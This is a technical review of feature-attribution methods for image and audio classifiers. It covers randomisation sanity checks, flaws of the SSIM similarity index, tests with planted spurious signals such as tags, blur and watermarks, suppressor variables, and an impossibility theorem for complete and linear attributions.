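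In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the network computes. The effect is strongest for mostly black pictures, such as handwritten digits, because a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero under any weights.

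In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised over 95% of the random labels but did no better than guessing on test images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. The researchers warn that an analyst could also mistake the Integrated Gradients maps of such a network for legitimate ones.

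A very simple network shows how a map can look sensible without any learning. Suppose the network slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform area, all nine neighbouring positions are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of an object, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. The map therefore traces outlines even if the filter is random, and viewers who expect a network to look at objects will find those outlines plausible.

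Passing the check is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the model's weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that failing the weight check is also harder to interpret than it seems. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which does poorly in some versions of the check. They covered highlighted regions with a blurred copy of the picture and recorded how far the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this measure than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which reverses their order in the weight check.

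Part of their explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact part and $g$ the random part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept a photograph classifier's layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and left grass and the surface of a lake mostly blank.

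This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when every layer was random and no learned $\phi$ was left.

### How the similarity index works and where it misleads

Most of the tests in this section compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, the index is

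$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\, m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\, \sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

The first factor compares the average brightness of the patches, $m_A$ and $m_B$. The second uses the patches' variances, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and their covariance, $\sigma_{AB}$, to measure whether their values rise and fall together. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominators away from zero. Software averages the result over all patches. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps usually score close to 0.

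Binder and colleagues proved that noise does very well when a low score is the goal, as it is in the weight check. Two independent noise patches have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor shrinks to

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}.$$

A method that drew random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

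The same expression shows the opposite problem for faint maps. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. The expression then equals about 0.01 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, but about 0.95 if the standard deviation is 0.005, although the two patches are just as unrelated. Two completely blank patches score exactly 1. Maps that are empty over most of the picture can therefore score high even if they disagree about the few pixels that matter.

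### Four kinds of fault

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested fifteen attribution methods on the classifier that had learned to tell birds from dogs by the sky and bamboo behind them. They compared each method's maps with two reference maps, the stricter of which gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. Against the stricter reference, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

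For the relaxed key, the researchers took each method's own map of the background without the animal and blanked out the place where the animal would stand. Scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. Because this key comes from the method under test, a high score means only that the map of the background hardly changed when the animal was added, and that the animal itself received little attribution. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored 0.98 on the relaxed key and 0.075 on the strict one. A map that is blank almost everywhere could produce that combination. For most of the methods, the strict scores still support the main conclusion that the maps highlighted the background, since random maps scored almost zero.

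For the second fault, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. They compared maps of mislabelled pictures from a network trained on these labels with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on the correct ones. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so the maps would give a developer little help in finding wrong labels. But it is unclear how many of the wrong labels the first network had learned. Its accuracy on the training images was 93.2%. If that figure counts agreement with the flipped labels, the network may have failed to learn as many as two thirds of them.

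The third fault, random weights in a photograph classifier, repeated the 2018 check with more methods. Guided Backpropagation failed again, along with PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one version of LRP. Adebayo and colleagues point to a proof by Sixt and colleagues that explains such failures. These methods pass scores down through the layers in a way that amounts to multiplying by one matrix after another, with mostly positive entries. Take the matrix

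$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it three times. Starting from $(1,0)$ gives $(14,13)$, and starting from $(0,1)$ gives $(13,14)$. The two starting points had nothing in common, but the results are nearly proportional. After many layers, the pattern that reaches the picture hardly depends on what the top of the network computed.

The fourth fault was to give a network pictures of a kind it was not trained on. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photographs, and compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothing. For the gradient, the digit network's map had a similarity of 0.70 to the clothing network's map, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001. The maps looked alike, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost unrelated. A developer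 could detect this fault by comparing the numbers, but only with a network trained on the right kind of picture, and a developer who had that network would have little reason to use the wrong one.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In the background test, the researchers knew what the network had learned before they looked at a map, which limits how well the test reflects practice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help when nobody suspects the shortcut. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they marked the pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

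To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class the network predicts for picture $x$, let $x^+$ be the same picture with the signal added, and let $j$ be the class that had the signal in training. The score is

$$P\big(f(x^+) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

the share of pictures from other predicted classes that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious. A network counted as normal only if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Networks in between were left out, so the experiment covers strong reliance and almost none.

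Write $M_s$ for a map from a spurious network, $M_n$ for a map from a normal one, and $T$ for a mask that gives all the credit to the signal. The researchers measured four similarities with SSIM:

- The known-signal measure compares $M_s(x^+)$ with $T$. It should be high.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares $M_s(x)$ with $M_n(x)$ on pictures without the signal. It should be low, because a developer who has never seen the signal needs the spurious network's maps to look unusual.
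- The false-alarm measure compares $M_n(x^+)$ with $M_s(x^+)$. It should be low.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares $M_n(x^+)$ with $T$. It should also be low, because the normal network ignores the signal.

As a rough guide, they treat similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results below are for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture.

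| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
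| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When a picture contained the tag and the network relied on it, all four methods highlighted the tag fairly well. Guided Backpropagation did best, even though it fails the weight check. But it produced similar maps for spurious and normal networks, so a developer could not have used them to tell the two apart.

The false alarms most weaken the case for treating a highlighted tag as proof of a fault. Maps from normal networks also resembled the mask, scoring from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three datasets. On the dog photographs, gradient maps from normal networks matched the mask better (0.76) than those from spurious networks (0.71). The index may explain part of this. A tag covers a small area, so the mask is almost entirely blank, and any faint map will agree with it over most of the picture. If this inflates the normal networks' scores, it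 inflates the known-signal scores too.

The cause-for-concern results are less clear than the paper's text suggests. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods did not reveal the tag when it was unknown. But for every method except Guided Backpropagation, the scores for the tag ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 across the datasets, which is weak similarity or close to it on their own scale, so the maps of the two kinds of network did differ. The tables don't show whether they differed more than the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starting points, which a developer would need to know. Even then, a difference would not identify the fault. A developer with only one network has no second map to compare, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray points to a missing tag.

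The methods seem to have failed to detect blur even when the researchers knew about it, with known-signal scores of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. However, an appendix table gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, under a label the paper doesn't define. If that label refers to the same measure, the maps would have found the blur about as well as they found the tag.

The paper's practical advice is more reliable than some of its measurements. To confirm that a network relies on a visible signal, a developer has to take pictures that contain the signal and compute maps for the class associated with it. A developer who already suspects the tag can do that, but one who doesn't would have to come across a tagged picture, compute a map for the right class and recognise the tag as a problem. A user study in the same paper found that participants did not reliably reject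 networks that relied on spurious signals when nobody had told them what to look for. This fits the cases from working models, where researchers often had another reason to be suspicious before they looked at a map.

### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same tests on two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for those pictures from its activations for others. The classifier's weights give a direction, and the concept's importance is how much the class score changes as the activations move along that direction.

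For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted signals and six regions that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the wrist. TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. The researchers found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any signal when they tested only the six anatomical regions. That is weak evidence of no difference, but TCAV is designed to test only the concepts it is given.

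ACE, a related method, tries to remove that limit by cutting pictures into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on one prediction. The influence of training picture $x_i$ on test picture $x_t$ is

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),$$

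where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It estimates how the loss on the test picture would change if the training picture counted for slightly more. Computing this for a deep network is slow and can be inaccurate, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate the network and used that instead.

If the test picture had the signal, the top of a spurious network's ranking contained more training pictures with the same signal. This worked for all three signals, including blur. But a common way to judge such rankings is to count how many of the top pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, and this count went up for spurious networks, so a developer who relied on it would have gained confidence in the faulty network. The developer also has to choose a test picture with the signal in it, which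 again requires luck or an existing suspicion about the signal.

### Software that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to these findings in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first showed that the similarity measures can fail badly. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the known-signal, cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures all came out at 0.965 or higher. But Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The contradiction probably comes from the strength of the noise relative to the constants in the index.

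Their alternative is to ask how well a classifier can tell, from a single map, whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind and then judged maps from the remaining 60. Guessing gives 50%. In theory, the best loss any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}(P_s, P_n),$$

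where $P_s$ and $P_n$ are the distributions of maps from the two kinds of network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because the loss was hard to estimate in practice.

The pictures showed computer-generated shapes, and the planted signals were a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture. With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on a dataset of flat shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on one of three-dimensional shapes. Noise maps gave 51%, as expected. Rankings of influential training examples scored between 68 and 89%, and a concept method scored between 57 and 74%.

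The classifier also succeeded on pictures that lacked the signal and came from classes that never had it in training. On the three-dimensional shapes, its accuracy on these pictures was at least 98.4%, although people could see nothing unusual in the maps. This is surprising because a perfectly faithful map of the shortcut would contain no clue for such a picture. When Cardozo and colleagues built artificial maps that behaved ideally, the classifier's accuracy on these pictures fell to chance. The real maps must therefore have contained some other trace of how the two groups of networks had been trained.

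So the maps did contain information about the fault, but a developer would struggle to use it, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks with known answers, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. The experiment didn't test whether a classifier trained on squares could recognise a network that relies on stripes. Until someone shows that it can, the method detects unknown shortcuts only in the sense that no person has to see them in the map.

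### Coughs in happy speech

A test on audio gave a more favourable result. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough at a random moment to every recording labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech, then trained a network to recognise four emotions. The network's AUC for "happy", the probability that it gives a randomly chosen happy recording a higher "happy" score than a randomly chosen recording of another emotion, was 0.761 on the original data and 0.943 with the coughs. The rise suggests that the network had learned to use the coughs.

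To find what the network used, the researchers cut each recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces. They made about 3,000 copies with different pieces silenced and noted the network's output for each. They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the output from the list of silenced pieces. The pieces most useful for this prediction got the highest importance scores. On average, these scores separated the coughs from the rest of the recording with an AUC of 0.92.

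The researchers conclude that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who knew nothing about it. That seems plausible here, because a cough is easy to recognise when someone plays the highlighted moment. But the cough, like the tag, is a distinct event in one place. The experiment did not include a faint hum throughout every happy recording, which would be closer to the blurred background.

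For one recording, Bolaños and colleagues also compared the faulty network's scores with those of a network trained on the original speech. The second network's scores were highest for the word "great", but the cough also got some importance. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that adding a cough may have shifted this network's output, because coughs were rare in its training data. If they are right, the explanation was faithful, even though the false-alarm measure would count it as a mistake. Some of the false alarms in the image tests may have a similar cause. A spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but the tag can still change the class score that an attribution map explains.

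Their other tests show why it helps to know the right answer. In one, a network counted kick-drum hits in short sequences of drum sounds. SHAP was the best method when judged by how far the output fell after the highest-scoring pieces were silenced, but the worst when judged by the known positions of the hits. Those positions were imperfect, since a drum hit fades quickly and its tail is nearly silent. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit, the AUC of the best method by this second measure rose to nearly 1, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

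### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Planted signals may differ from natural ones, so it is unclear how far these results apply to natural shortcuts. In the 2022 image tests, the signal was tied to one class and the networks relied on it heavily. Natural shortcuts are often weaker and more mixed, like the copyright tag that appeared on only about a fifth of the horse pictures, which should make them harder to find. But a natural shortcut may also appear in many pictures that a developer would look at anyway, whereas the cause-for-concern measure assumes the developer never sees the signal.

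In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for natural shortcuts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because units in such networks often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the prediction. They showed crowd workers the five pictures that activated each unit most strongly, heatmaps of where the unit responded, and altered pictures that exaggerated what it responded to. The workers judged whether the unit was responding to part of the labelled object, a separate object or the background.

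The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 units responded to something other than the object, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. These units came from 93 of the 232 classes. Singla and Feizi then added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the loss of accuracy in ordinary networks. For pictures of drakes, noise on any shortcut region lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any highlighted part of the bird lowered it by less than 5%.

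Heatmaps can help find an unknown shortcut, since nobody had to suspect fingers in advance. But the procedure differs from looking at maps of a network's output. It selects the pictures in which a unit responds most strongly and adds the exaggerated versions, because a heatmap alone can be ambiguous. A person is then asked directly whether the highlighted thing belongs to the object. In one example, a heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the exaggerated picture showed that the unit responded to the wires. Such overlaps also weaken the noise test, since noise on the wires falls partly on the cougar.

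Singla and Feizi did not plant faults, so they could not count the shortcuts they missed. They acknowledge that their approach may not work for signals that have no location in the picture, such as a person's gender. Blur caused the same difficulty in the planted tests, at least judging by the main results.

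## Why maps highlight features that carry no information

In the tests with planted tags, maps from networks that hardly reacted to a tag still resembled a mask of it. The similarity index may partly explain this, but a map can also highlight a feature unrelated to the label regardless of the index. In the simplest case, there are only two features and the map is perfectly faithful to the model.

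### A useful feature that is unrelated to the label

Let $y$ be 1 for people with a disease and −1 for healthy people, in equal numbers. One measurement picks up $y$ plus noise $s$ that has nothing to do with the disease. A second measurement picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = y + s, \qquad x_2 = s.$$

A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ then outputs

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 y + (w_1 + w_2)\, s.$$

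The noise cancels only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the sign of $x_1$ alone predicts $y$ correctly 84% of the time. A model that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, but adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises accuracy to 100%. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

A patient with $y = 1$ and $s = 2$ has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradient is $(1, -1)$. With a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give $(3, -2)$. A value of 2 for $x_2$ is equally common among sick and healthy patients, but a doctor could easily read the −2 as evidence that this patient is healthy.

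In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used an example to warn brain researchers against interpreting the weights of linear models. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a version in which one brain connection measures a mental ability minus the effect of head motion, and another measures only head motion. Adding the two with equal weights predicts the ability perfectly, although the second connection has nothing to do with the ability.

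*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes. If the level were 10 in healthy women and 12 in healthy men, and the disease added 2, a reading of 12 would be normal for a man but a sign of disease in a woman. A good model would therefore have to use sex, even if the disease were equally common in both sexes. A clinician who saw sex highlighted might wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

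The maps correctly show that the model uses $x_2$, but $x_2$ is not a shortcut, because it does not predict the label. A developer who mistook $x_2$ for a shortcut and removed it would lower accuracy from 100% to 84%.

Relying on a suppressor can still be risky. Suppose that in another hospital the noise in $x_2$ is as strong as the noise in $x_1$ but unrelated to it. The model $x_1 - x_2$ then adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls to about 76%, worse than using $x_1$ alone. A map of the original model can't be used to tell whether the noise in the two measurements will stay related.

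### Methods that ignore suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general case. Both measurements contain noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first contains $y$. The best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

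The suppressor gets some weight whenever the noises are correlated, and it can get more than the informative feature. With $c = 0.9$ and $\sigma_1 = 3\sigma_2$, its weight is 2.7 times as large, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds LRP, since its scores also depend on the weights when the model is linear.

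Deletion tests of faithfulness give higher scores to maps that highlight such features. In the first example, setting $x_2$ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, so a map that highlights $x_2$ scores better than one that leaves it blank. This is the right result if the goal is to find which features the model uses.

Haufe and colleagues proposed scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

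$$a_i = \text{Cov}\big(x_i, f(x)\big).$$

The output in the example is $y$, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Brain researchers have adopted the method, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

The drawback is that these scores describe the data more than the model. Suppose we add a third measurement $x_3 = y + t$, where $t$ is independent noise, and keep the model $x_1 - x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. The covariance of $x_3$ with the output is 1, the same as for $x_1$. If $x_3$ were a hospital's tag, a developer checking whether the model uses it would get a false alarm.

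The 2021 benchmark shows the same trade-off. Wilming and colleagues generated 8 × 8 pixel images in which the class affected only the left half, while a distracting pattern covered both upper corners. They trained linear classifiers and measured how well each method's scores separated the pixels related to the class from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME's median was about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The covariance scores came close to 1, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the same idea to neural networks.

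PatternNet and PatternAttribution are among the methods that failed the random-weight check. Their maps of single pictures in the benchmark closely matched their averages over the whole dataset and barely resembled the picture they were supposed to explain. (One of the benchmark's authors, Klaus-Robert Müller, also helped to develop LRP, so the criticism does not come only from rivals.)

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to combine the two approaches. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then converts that model's weights in the same way as Haufe's covariance scores. After extensive tuning on a benchmark of non-linear tasks, it highlighted fewer suppressors there than other methods did. A developer with an undiagnosed fault can't tune it this way, because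 they don't know which features the map should highlight.

Whether highlighting a suppressor counts as an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the label by itself. This definition suits someone looking for risk factors, but it excludes features that are informative only in combination. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and let the label be their product. Each flip alone is statistically independent of the label, so neither could be important under this definition, although together they determine the label.

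### An impossibility theorem

In the suppressor example, the map describes the model correctly, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion. For more flexible models, some popular maps can fail even to indicate how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for methods that are both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024). A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

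The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves within a fixed distance of its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, or a developer may want to know whether the output reacts to changes in a watermark's pixels.

There are two main conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range being asked about, as an all-black picture usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with almost any behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

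Under these conditions, every rule for reading the answer off the map satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule reports the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the rule doesn't report it when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case values across the models in the class. Flipping a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

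Two models with one feature can get the same attribution score even though they behave differently near the input. Let the input be 10 and the baseline 0. Model A rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 9, then stays flat until 11. Model B rises from 0 to 2 over the same range, then falls steadily to 0 at 11, passing through 1 at 10. Near the input, small changes to the feature don't affect A's output but strongly affect B's. A complete method must still give the feature a score of $f(10) - f(0) = 1$ in both models, so the score alone can't distinguish them. With more features, the same is true of models that depend on only one of them, because completeness and linearity together give that feature all the credit.

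This worst-case result means that the map alone cannot guarantee a better answer than a guess, though SHAP may still be useful on most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average behaviour. For a family of simple curves $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong about whether the curve was rising or falling at least a quarter of the time.

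They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the maps predicted the change in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. But the image tests are weak evidence about tags, because each "feature" was a single pixel, and a network can depend heavily on a tag without reacting much to any one of its pixels.

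The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- If the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour exactly.
- For tiny changes, the gradient is reliable by definition.
- If the question is about the baseline itself, a complete score can be informative. In the one-feature example, it correctly gives the drop in output when the feature goes back to 0. With several features, interactions complicate this, as in the product example.
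- A developer can change the feature and run the model again. This always works with enough runs, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change.

Running the model again is the same kind of test as removing the tag from the horse pictures, but it can take many runs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a model's reaction to ten watermark pixels, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A developer who already suspects a tag needs far fewer runs because they can remove the whole tag at once.

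### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested a simpler explanation for highlighted watermarks, that the map mostly reflects what stands out in the picture. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, a light, translucent logo in a fixed position near the top. In the second, balanced version, half of each had it. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

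The networks trained on the class-dependent watermarks had learned a shortcut. Their average AUC was 0.92 on data with the same pattern and 0.79 on balanced data. Networks trained on balanced data stayed at about 0.89 on all three versions.

The researchers then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. Two of the methods were versions of LRP. LRP-ε is the version described earlier, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The others were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP that uses gradients) and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation. The measure was the average absolute score in the watermark's pixels $W$, divided by the average over all $n$ pixels:

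$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i|}.$$

The table shows results for cat pictures with the watermark. A value of 2 means a watermark pixel gets twice the average score. The last two rows do not involve a network.

| Method | Class-dependent in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
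| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Whether a picture had the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been class-dependent or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3%. The highest values are in the last column, although the first should stand out if the maps mainly showed what the networks had learned to rely on.

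The maps also failed to show half of the shortcut. In the class-dependent data, a missing watermark indicated a cat as reliably as a watermark indicated a dog. Yet on cat pictures without a watermark, Integrated Gradients gave the area where the watermark would have been only 1.11 times the average score.

The edge filter adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero in a uniform area and large at a sharp edge. The filter's maps looked much like the networks' maps, and its RIW was close to the values for balanced training. But one similar score doesn't show that the methods detect edges, so Clark and colleagues ran another test. They inverted the coding, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, the networks did about as well as before, and the edge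 filter's absolute scores did not change.

Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's pixels less importance when the watermark was there than when it was not, and Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still behaved like the edge filter, though LRP-αβ did not do so consistently across all the settings.

The formulas explain most of this. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, and in a network of ReLUs LRP-ε reduces to gradient times input. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.9 and the model's output is twice the brightness. In the usual coding, the gradient is 2 and the score is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. In the inverted coding, the pixel's value is 0.1, the gradient is −2 and the score is −0.2. The model's output is the same, but the score is only a ninth as large in magnitude. Using black as the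 baseline, which now has the value 1, restores the score: $(0.1 - 1) \times (-2) = 1.8$. The default baseline of zero is therefore partly at fault. But a different baseline only moves the problem to other features. For example, a black tag would score zero against a black baseline.

A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. The networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when a shortcut based on lightness stopped working. Four of the methods again gave lightness a larger share of the importance in brighter pictures, whether or not the networks had learned the shortcut. Deconvolution was the exception because it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned the shortcut, as a useful method should.

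### Other readings of the watermark result

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, such as high brightness or contrast, drives attribution largely independently of the model. The inverted coding is strong evidence that salience matters, but the claim that its effect is largely independent of the model is harder to support.

The figure of 3% understates the effect of training. It covers only two of the three kinds of training, and with all three included, training explains 8 to 31% of the variance. It also pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those pictures outweighs every other effect. The published means and standard errors imply that on watermarked pictures alone, the difference between class-dependent and balanced training explains roughly 9% of the variance for Deconvolution and 19% for LRP-αβ. That is still too little for a developer to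 diagnose one network from one map, especially as the scores are averages over five networks.

The networks may also have responded to the watermark for different reasons. Those trained on balanced data could have used it as a suppressor, to recover the fur underneath. The watermark disturbed the networks trained without watermarks, and their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced test data. A faithful map might highlight the watermark in all three cases. The experiment did not measure how much the watermark changed each network's output on each picture, so it can't distinguish faithful highlighting from the effect of brightness.

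Taking absolute values also discards information. Suppose two watermark pixels score 3 and 3 in a network that relies on the watermark, and 3 and −3 in a network that cancels it out. The average absolute score is 3 in both networks, but the signed scores add up to 6 in the first and 0 in the second. RIW also covers only one region, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may have received at least as much importance as the watermark.

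The choice of methods limits the result too. Three of the five methods multiply by the input or its distance from a baseline, and Deconvolution is closely related to a method that had already failed the random-weight check. The experiment left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which passed that check, as well as LIME and occlusion. The watermark study also used only one fairly small network design. Haufe co-authored this study, the Wilming papers and PatternLocal, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

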